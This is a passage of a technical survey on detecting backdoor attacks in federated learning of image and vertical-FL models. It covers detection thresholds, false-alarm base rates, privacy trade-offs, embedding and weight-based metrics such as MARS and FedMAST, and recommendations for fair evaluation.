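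The server can also exclude a fixed number of clients, but if it always removes two of ten, it loses 20% of the honest updates whenever nobody attacks. SABRE-FL's rule has the same drawback. Underestimating the number of attackers is worse. In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026) set Multi-Krum to tolerate two attackers among ten simulated drones. With two attackers, the backdoor's success rate was 0.6 percentage points higher than in an honest model. It was 16.1 points higher with three attackers and 28.4 points higher with four.

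A threshold can also adapt to the scores in each round. An obvious choice is the mean plus three standard deviations, but this fails in small groups. Among ten clients, a single outlier inflates the standard deviation so much that it can never lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids this. It is the median distance of the scores from their own median, so a few extreme scores hardly affect it. The threshold is then

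$$\theta = \text{median} + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

where the factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation for normally distributed scores. Suppose ten clients have a median score of 1.3 and a MAD of 0.15. The threshold is 1.97, and the server flags an attacker who scores 2.6. If honest clients' data varied more and the MAD were 0.45, the threshold would be 3.30 and the same attacker would pass.

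If scores are normally distributed and there are many clients, this rule would flag only about one honest client in 700 when no attacker is present. Real scores are less regular. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) uses the rule in FedMAST, a weight-based defense that combines several scores. Across six attacks, FedMAST rejected between 4.2% and 23.8% of honest updates. One of its tests flags clients that score above both the 85th percentile and a set minimum, instead of using the MAD, so it can flag up to 15% of clients even if all of them are honest.

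Soft weighting reduces a suspicious client's influence instead of excluding the client. Jedrzejczak and colleagues use it for models that detect fake GPS signals. The attacker wants the model to accept a fake signal when one of its measurements has a particular value. The server takes records of known fake signals, replaces one measurement at a time with a value typical of authentic signals, and checks how many of these records each client's model still recognizes as fake. This compares outputs rather than embeddings, but the scoring would work for either. If $d_i$ is client $i$'s recognition rate and $m$ is the median rate, the suspicion score and the weight are

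$$s_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{m - d_i}{\text{MAD}}\right), \qquad \text{weight}_i \propto a_i\, e^{-\max(0,\; s_i - 2)}$$

where $a_i$ is the model's accuracy on the server's clean data. The server uses the highest $s_i$ over all the measurements it tested. Scores below 2 carry no penalty. In development runs, this dead zone cut the share of honest updates that received less than half the normal weight from 20.5% to 0.3%. FLARE's weights have no dead zone, so clients with few votes lose influence even when nobody attacks.

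The method depends on honest clients responding alike. Suppose the attacker's recognition rate is 20 points below the median. If the MAD is 1 point, the suspicion score is 20 and the attacker's weight is practically zero. If the MAD is 10 points, the score is 2 and there is no penalty. The experiments followed this pattern:

| Share of fake signals in clients' data | Malicious updates flagged | Rise in backdoor success, weighting only | Rise in backdoor success, weighting and median |
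|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all clients | 100% | 0.4 points | −2.7 points |
| From 19% to 59% | 8% | 23.7 points | 6.5 points |
| From 12% to 72% | 0% | 24.8 points | 10.0 points |

For the last column, the server took the median of each parameter across the weighted updates instead of their sum. With uneven data, the median did almost as well without the weights. Shrinking the dead zone to 0.5 in the middle setting raised detection to only 38.9% and increased false alarms to 11.8%.

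### Most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose one of 100 clients is malicious and the server picks ten clients per round for 1,000 rounds. Of the 10,000 updates, about 100 are malicious and 9,900 are honest. A detector that catches 90% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones raises 90 true alarms and 198 false ones:

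$$\frac{90}{90 + 198} \approx 31\%$$

Fewer than a third of the alarms are correct, and ten poisoned updates still get through. For 90% of the alarms to be correct, the server would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. With FedRACE's best detection rate of 99.3% and a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, about 46% would be correct.

Experiments tend to understate this problem because they use many attackers. If ten of the 100 clients were malicious, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and 180 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be correct. With one attacker, about 900 of the 1,000 rounds contain no malicious client, so a detector's behavior in those rounds matters most. A server that excluded the most suspicious client in every round would discard about 900 honest updates, even if it ranked the attacker first whenever the attacker took part.

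### What repeated flags add

The server can combine evidence about the same client from several rounds. Before any alarm, the odds that a given client is malicious are 1 to 99. Each alarm multiplies the odds by $0.90/0.02 = 45$, provided that errors in different rounds are independent:

| Alarms in a row | Probability that the client is malicious |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

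*TrustFed* (2023) treats the search for attackers as a sequential test in which the server audits some of the clients over several rounds.

False alarms often fall on the same honest clients, because a client whose data look strange in one round will probably look strange in the next. Subramanian and colleagues found that five honest clients accounted for 33.2% of FedMAST's false alarms but only 6.5% of honest updates. FedMAST rejected their updates 69.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. If it flags an attacker 90% of the time, each alarm multiplies the odds that a client is the attacker rather than one of these five by only 1.3.

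In one attack, the honest clients flagged most often had close to average class mixes, so a server couldn't have identified them by their labels. Clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, but average accuracy can stay high even when the model performs poorly for the people whose data the server keeps rejecting.

History is more useful when the server compares a client's updates with that client's earlier ones. The LGA attack aligns each layer of a malicious update with honest updates, so the update looks ordinary in any single round. FedMAST measures how strongly each update is concentrated along a few directions and keeps a running average of this signed score across the rounds the client joins. Random variation largely cancels out in the average, but a steady drift remains. FedMAST caught 99.7% of the malicious updates with the running average and 29.6% without it. Removing the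 average also raised the attack success rate from 1.2% to 24.1%.

In *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), the server first clusters updates using only the layers on which clients disagree most. It then averages each client's alignment score over all its appearances and uses this history to readmit suspects that appear honest. For the clients it still rejects, it replaces only the suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted client, so a rejected honest client still contributes its other layers. The false-positive rate stayed below 10% on non-IID data, compared with 31–32% for the closest defense of similar effectiveness.

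All of this requires clients to keep the same identity, and an attacker who can register again under a new name starts with a clean record. It also takes time. FedMAST uses the running average only after a client has appeared five times. In one of Dao and colleagues' benchmark settings, 30 of 3,550 clients take part in each round, so a client needs about 590 rounds to appear five times.

### The conflict with privacy

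Most of these detectors need each client's individual update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 5 and 3. After masking, they might send 13, −1 and −2. The server still gets the correct sum, 10, but it can't work out the individual updates, so it can't tell which client sent an unusual one.

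Several proposals try to recover some ability to detect attackers. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two. PEAR calculates similarities between encrypted updates and weights clients accordingly. FedGT uses group testing, in which the server examines sums over overlapping groups of clients. For example, it could arrange nine clients in a three-by-three grid and aggregate each row and each column. If one row and one column look suspicious, the client where they cross is probably malicious. Clients have less privacy, however, because each sum combines three updates instead of nine. Averaging within a group also dilutes any shift the attacker plants. *DSFL* (2025) also aggregates clients in groups, with two servers.

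Protocols such as ELSA guard against participants who break the aggregation rules, but *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) notes that these protocols are still resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters. The paper also shows that, even with secure aggregation, a dishonest server could extract information about the clients' data from the summed updates.

Embeddings can also reveal private information. A server that has the class means, (3,0) for stop signs and (0,3.5) for the other class, and receives the average (2.7, 0.35) can calculate that 90% of the client's signs are stop signs. Embeddings of single images may reveal more. Sending only the average for one suspected class, as in the defense for continual federated learning, hides the individual images and the class mix. Running the detector in protected hardware keeps the embeddings on the client.

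A server with its own probe set, as in FLARE, doesn't need clients' embeddings, but their updates can also leak information. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) shows that a server can infer the labels in a client's data from that client's update, even after several passes of local training. Tan and colleagues criticize earlier methods for leaking private information by exchanging statistics about image style. DoBlock doesn't share these statistics directly, but clients train its infuser on the style of their own images, so the infuser may reveal some of the same information.

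## Does a small distance mean that there is no backdoor?

A backdoored model can produce a small embedding distance if the backdoor barely works, or if its effect lies in a layer, a class or a set of weights that the measurement misses. Conversely, an honest client with unusual data can produce a large distance.

### Traces in images, embeddings and weights

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues tested whether different ways of measuring a backdoor's traces agree. They ran ten attacks on four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette), mostly at two poisoning rates, which gave 76 backdoored ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10 they also trained VGG-16, another convolutional network, and ViT-Small, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained all the networks centrally.

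They looked for traces in three places:

- In the image, ten metrics compare a picture with its triggered copy.
- In the embeddings, they used the silhouette score, a variant of the sliced Wasserstein distance, and the class-specific overlap index described earlier.
- In the parameters, they estimated how sensitive each channel is, how much the trigger changes its output, and a combination of the two.

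To put the metrics on one scale, they ranked the models within each dataset. These are the average ranks, where 0 is the smallest trace and 1 the largest:

| Attack | Trigger | Image | Embeddings | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Sticker | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Faint overlay | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Coarser colors | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
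| Adap-Patch | Patches, some labels left correct | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Overlay, some labels left correct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Optimized noise, all labels correct | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Optimized noise, all labels correct | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch, weights edited directly | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack has the smallest trace in all three places. BppAttack is the hardest to see in the image but one of the easier attacks to find inside the network. Grond is the most balanced, and even its worst rank is 0.42.

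Metrics of the same kind ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.69 for image metrics and 0.61 for embedding metrics. The average correlation between image and embedding metrics was −0.09, so a barely visible trigger is no evidence of a small embedding distance. The average between image and parameter metrics was −0.28, which would mean that fainter triggers leave larger traces in the weights. This result is less certain because the 95% interval included zero when the researchers pooled the datasets and accounted for having only ten attacks.

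The embedding rankings also depend on the network. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the two convolutional networks gave similar rankings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85 and a Kendall correlation of 0.73, which means they ordered roughly 86% of all pairs of attacks the same way. ResNet-18 and the transformer had a Kendall correlation of only 0.35 and agreed on about 68% of pairs. Failed attacks explain part of the gap. WaNet's success rate was 98.5% on ResNet-18 but 22.1% on the transformer, and its sliced Wasserstein distance was 1.83 on ResNet-18 but 0.29 on the transformer. The sticker attack succeeded every time on both networks, and its distance was 2.01 on ResNet-18 and 2.72 on the transformer.

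### How a single score can mislead

The silhouette score treats all poisoned images as one group. If they form separate groups by source class, the score can be low even though every group is far from the target class.

Suppose embeddings are single numbers. Clean images of the target class lie at −1 and 1, triggered images from class A at 4 and 6, and triggered images from class B at −4 and −6. The average silhouette score is −0.02, which normally indicates complete overlap. The score is this low because the triggered images of class A are farther from those of class B than from the clean ones. For each source class on its own, the spreads of the triggered and clean images add up to 2 and their means are 5 apart, so the class-specific index is 0.4, which indicates clear separation.

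WaNet's triggered images form groups by source class. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of images poisoned, the silhouette score was 0.38 for WaNet and 0.47 for the overlay attack, so WaNet seems better hidden. The class-specific index was 0.64 for WaNet and 0.74 for the overlay. A higher index means more overlap, so by this measure the overlay seems better hidden. But the difference in the index is too small to prove much, because the index typically changed by 12% on CIFAR-10 when the researchers repeated only the t-SNE step.

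### Small distances from failed backdoors

If the trigger doesn't change the model's answer, it has no need to move the embedding far. These four models illustrate how this affects two of the metrics:

| Attack, dataset and share poisoned | Attack success rate | Sliced Wasserstein distance | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack, Tiny ImageNet, 5% | 98.4% | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| BppAttack, Tiny ImageNet, 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
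| Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10, 0.3% | 92.2% | 1.91 | 0.05 |
| Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10, 5% | 30.1% | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The distance follows the success rate, but the silhouette score does not. Tajalli and colleagues calculated the distance from triggered test images and the silhouette score from the poisoned training images. With few poisoned images, BppAttack's network probably memorized them without learning a general rule, so they stand apart from the clean training images, but the trigger has almost no effect on new images. Adap-Patch's poisoned training images blend in with the clean ones, but the full trigger still moves the embeddings of test images about three quarters as far as a sticker does at the same poisoning rate.

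Adap-Patch's success rate exceeded 60% in only two of eight configurations. The researchers therefore retrained the successful CIFAR-10 configuration 14 times, with different random seeds and target classes. In 13 of the 15 runs, including the original, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time, and the silhouette score never exceeded 0.20. The lowest score among 28 models with four other attacks was 0.37. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those models had 5% of their images poisoned instead of 0.3%, but an overlay attack at 0.3% still scored 0.28. A working backdoor can therefore leave only a small trace in the training embeddings, at least on CIFAR-10. The sliced Wasserstein distance did not separate Adap-Patch from the other attacks.

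A distance is thus hard to interpret without the attack's success rate, and a server needs the trigger to measure either one. In the global model, a small distance may also mean only that the attack is at an early stage.

The experiments involved no clients, so not all of their results apply to federated learning. The disagreement between metrics should carry over, because it comes from what each metric measures. The link between distance and attack success should also carry over, because it follows from the linear last layer. The ranking of the attacks may not, because these networks trained from scratch for 200 passes over the data, whereas a client trains for a few passes from a shared starting point. Half of the ten attacks also assume that the attacker can only supply data, but a malicious client can do more than that.

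### Stealth scores in vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, the server receives embeddings and can measure them directly. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, compared nine attacks and eight defenses on CIFAR-10 and five datasets with realistic divisions of features between parties. To score how well an attack hides, they take the largest absolute entry of an embedding, $\lVert h(x) \rVert_\infty$, and compare it with the training data:

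$$S(x) = \min\left\{1,\ 2\left(1 - F\left(\lVert h(x) \rVert_\infty\right)\right)\right\}$$

Here $F$ is the share of training embeddings whose largest entry is no bigger than that of the embedding being scored. An embedding whose largest entry is at or below the median scores 1, and one at the 99th percentile scores 0.02. If the server knows a record's label, it compares the record only with training records of that class. Otherwise it compares the record with all training records.

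The researchers then calculated the ROC-AUC, the probability that a random clean record scores higher than a random triggered one. It was close to 1 when attacks worked and about 0.6 to 0.7 when they succeeded less than 20% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The results with and without labels agreed closely, with a correlation of up to 0.98. As in the image experiments, the attacks that were hard to detect had often failed.

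That doesn't make the score a reliable detector. Only two of the nine attacks limit how unusual their embeddings look, and neither limit is strict. One lets triggered embeddings grow as large as the largest clean ones, and embeddings that large are already suspicious. An attacker who knew about the score could rotate embeddings instead of enlarging them. In the stop-sign example, the largest entries of the four clean embeddings are 2, 4, 3 and 3, and those of the triggered embeddings are 4, 2, 3 and 3. The two sets are equally large, but their means are 4.24 apart.

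Zhao and colleagues also found a wide gap between published results and realistic conditions. The attacks all require some knowledge of the task, such as a few labeled records or the model's output probabilities, which the server does not have to share. The defenses designed for this setting all rely on clean reference embeddings, which a server may not have. When the researchers ran every attack with the same networks and training settings, the VILLAIN attack scored 10.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.0% in the tests of FILTER. Another attack, BAEVFL, fell from 100% success to 0% within two passes over the data, then returned to 100% two passes later.

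The success rates include records from the target class, so a model without a backdoor would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on a dataset with two classes. VILLAIN's 10.0% on CIFAR-10 therefore shows no effect from the backdoor, and its 55.3% on a two-class dataset is only slightly above the baseline.

Defenses could also look better than they were because they lowered the attack success rate by making the model useless. On KUHAR, a dataset with 18 classes, VFLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 20.5% to 6.2%, but the model's F1 score on clean data, averaged over the classes, fell from 62.8% to 0.3%.

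### MARS: sensitivity instead of distance

Since attacks that hide in embeddings may leave traces in the weights, a server can look there as well. Most of the metrics in the image experiments need the trigger or the poisoned images, but the sensitivity of a channel can be calculated from the weights alone. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, built a federated defense on this. They start from the average change that the trigger causes in the output $F_k$ of neuron $k$ in layer $l$, which they call its backdoor energy:

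$$E_k = \mathbb{E}_x \left\lVert F_k(x) - F_k(x \oplus g) \right\rVert$$

This is the paired embedding distance for a single neuron. The server knows neither $x$ nor $g$, so the researchers derive an upper bound:

$$E_k \ \le\ \lVert f_k \rVert_{\text{Lip}} \ \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \lVert f^{(i)} \rVert_{\text{Lip}}\ \ \mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - x \oplus g \rVert$$

The first factor is the neuron's own Lipschitz constant, its greatest sensitivity to its input. The product covers the earlier layers, and the last factor is the size of the trigger in the image. Within one layer, only the first factor differs between neurons, so MARS uses it as the energy. This justifies comparing neurons in the same layer of the same model. But MARS compares different clients' models, whose earlier layers also differ, so the support for that comparison comes from the experiments. A high upper bound also doesn't mean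 that the trigger changes the neuron's output much.

For each client, the server lists the highest 5% of energies in every layer. It then divides the clients into two clusters by the Wasserstein distance between their lists. This distance ignores the order of the values, which would be misleading because a backdoor can occupy different neurons in different clients' models. In the paper's example, two backdoored models have the energies (1,2,3,4,5) and (5,5,3,2,2), and a clean one has (1,1,1,1,1). By Euclidean distance, the first backdoored model is closer to the clean one (5.48) than to the other backdoored one (6.16). By Wasserstein distance, the backdoored models are 0.4 apart and at least 2 from the clean one. If the clusters are less than 0.03 apart, the server accepts every client. Otherwise, it rejects the cluster with the higher energies.

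The tests used 100 clients with moderately non-IID data, and four of the 20 clients in each round were malicious. CerP tunes its trigger and keeps malicious models close to honest ones. 3DFed adds noise and decoy models, and hides a marker in its updates to find out whether the server accepted them. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where about 10% again means that the backdoor failed:

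| Defense | Model replacement | CerP | 3DFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.7% | 10.0% | 97.3% |
| FLAME | 8.7% | 10.6% | 97.5% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.3% | 72.0% | 97.9% |
| MARS | 9.4% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

Against 3DFed, MARS detected every malicious model and rejected no benign ones, even when the data was much more uneven or 95% of clients were malicious. It also detected 99.2% of malicious models in a test with A3FL. Wan and colleagues did not test attacks that deliberately align triggered embeddings with the target class, so it is unknown whether MARS would detect such attacks.

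MARS normally skips the fully connected layers to save time, so the researchers tested attackers who changed only the last one. MARS missed all of these attackers, but their backdoor succeeded only 9.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that the unchanged earlier layers gave clean and triggered images nearly identical embeddings, so the last layer had little difference by which to separate them. When attackers also changed two convolutional blocks, the backdoor succeeded 56.6% of the time without a defense, and MARS caught all of the attackers.

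An attacker who knows about MARS can add the energies to their training loss, with a weight $\lambda$. Up to $\lambda = 0.01$, MARS still caught every malicious model. At 0.05, the malicious models had lower energies than the honest ones, so the server accepted every malicious model and rejected 97.5% of the honest ones. Keeping the larger cluster instead of the one with lower energies caught every malicious model again, but this version needs an honest majority in each round. The experiments also didn't cover values between 0.01 and 0.05, where the energies of malicious and honest models may overlap and the clusters may no longer separate them.

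### FedMAST: several tests at once

FedMAST combines many signals so that an attacker who suppresses one may still stand out in another. Subramanian and colleagues calculate 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction, how the change is divided among layers, and the shape of its distribution. The server compares the update with others in the same round and with updates it accepted earlier. It also checks four pairs of features that an attacker may find hard to keep normal at the same time. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ measure how unusual the two features of a pair are, the pair's score is $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$. For example, if both values are 2.5, the score is about 3.5. One pair combines the distance from earlier updates with the amount of change in a late layer, because an attacker may keep the whole update ordinary by concentrating the change in that layer.

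An update that fails two of the three tests is normally rejected. The running average that tracks a client's drift across rounds works separately and can exclude a client by itself. The share of malicious updates that each test flagged depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Same round | Feature pairs | Earlier updates | Drift across rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled model replacement | 86.5% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 64.5% |
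| Neurotoxin | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Trigger split among clients | 95.6% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 34.6% |
| 3DFed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LGA | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 89.0% |

A server with only the first three tests would have missed nearly all LGA updates, and one that tracked only drift would have missed 3DFed entirely. With everything combined, the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 was between 0.9% and 2.6% over the last 100 rounds. Detection was only partly responsible for this, because when a round looks suspicious, the server also takes the median of each parameter over the accepted updates instead of the average. It did so in 98% of the rounds with LGA attackers.

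The researchers also built an attack against FedMAST that evens out the change across layers and blends the update with simulated honest ones. It succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 26.2% against FLAME. This attacker didn't optimize against the drift score, the only test that reliably caught LGA. FedMAST started with statistics from 50 rounds without attackers. Without those statistics, a model-replacement attack got through in the first two rounds and reached about 20% success, but the server rejected every malicious update after that.

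In tests with LGA and more uneven data, FedMAST rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates. Neither FedMAST nor MARS examines embeddings, so a server could combine either one with an embedding-based detector. Adding a detector can catch more attackers but can also reject more honest clients.

### What a fair test must include

A test of a distance-based detector should state which layer it uses and measure other layers too, because an attacker can keep one layer's output normal. For each source class, it should report the distance from triggered inputs to both that class and the target class. It should also include test images with the full trigger, because Adap-Patch would look almost harmless if only poisoned training images were measured.

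The test should use several metrics on the raw embeddings, over repeated training runs. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with five random seeds, the sliced Wasserstein distance typically varied by only 1.4%, but the attacks still changed places in the ranking because their values were close. Channel sensitivity varied by about 17%. Researchers should report clean accuracy and attack success rate with every distance, and measure the attack success rate over many rounds, without images from the target class.

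The clients should differ in what their inputs look like as well as in their mix of classes, and some rounds should contain no attacker, to measure false alarms.

The choice of attacks matters as much, because a detector tested only on attacks like SABLE would look better than it is. Herath and colleagues intend SABLE's separation penalty to teach the model a consistent shift for the trigger, whatever the person or background in the photo. If every image's embedding moves in roughly the same direction, little cancels out in the mean, and the embedding distance is large. The test therefore also needs attacks that match the target class and attacks that stay close to the source class.

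Finally, the attacker should know the detector and train against its exact score, using the same layer and a realistic estimate of the server's probe set. The penalty's weight should rise in small steps, with the detection rate and the attack success rate reported at each step. Testing a single strong penalty is not enough, because it can push the malicious models' scores past those of the honest models and make them stand out again, as happened when MARS kept the larger cluster.
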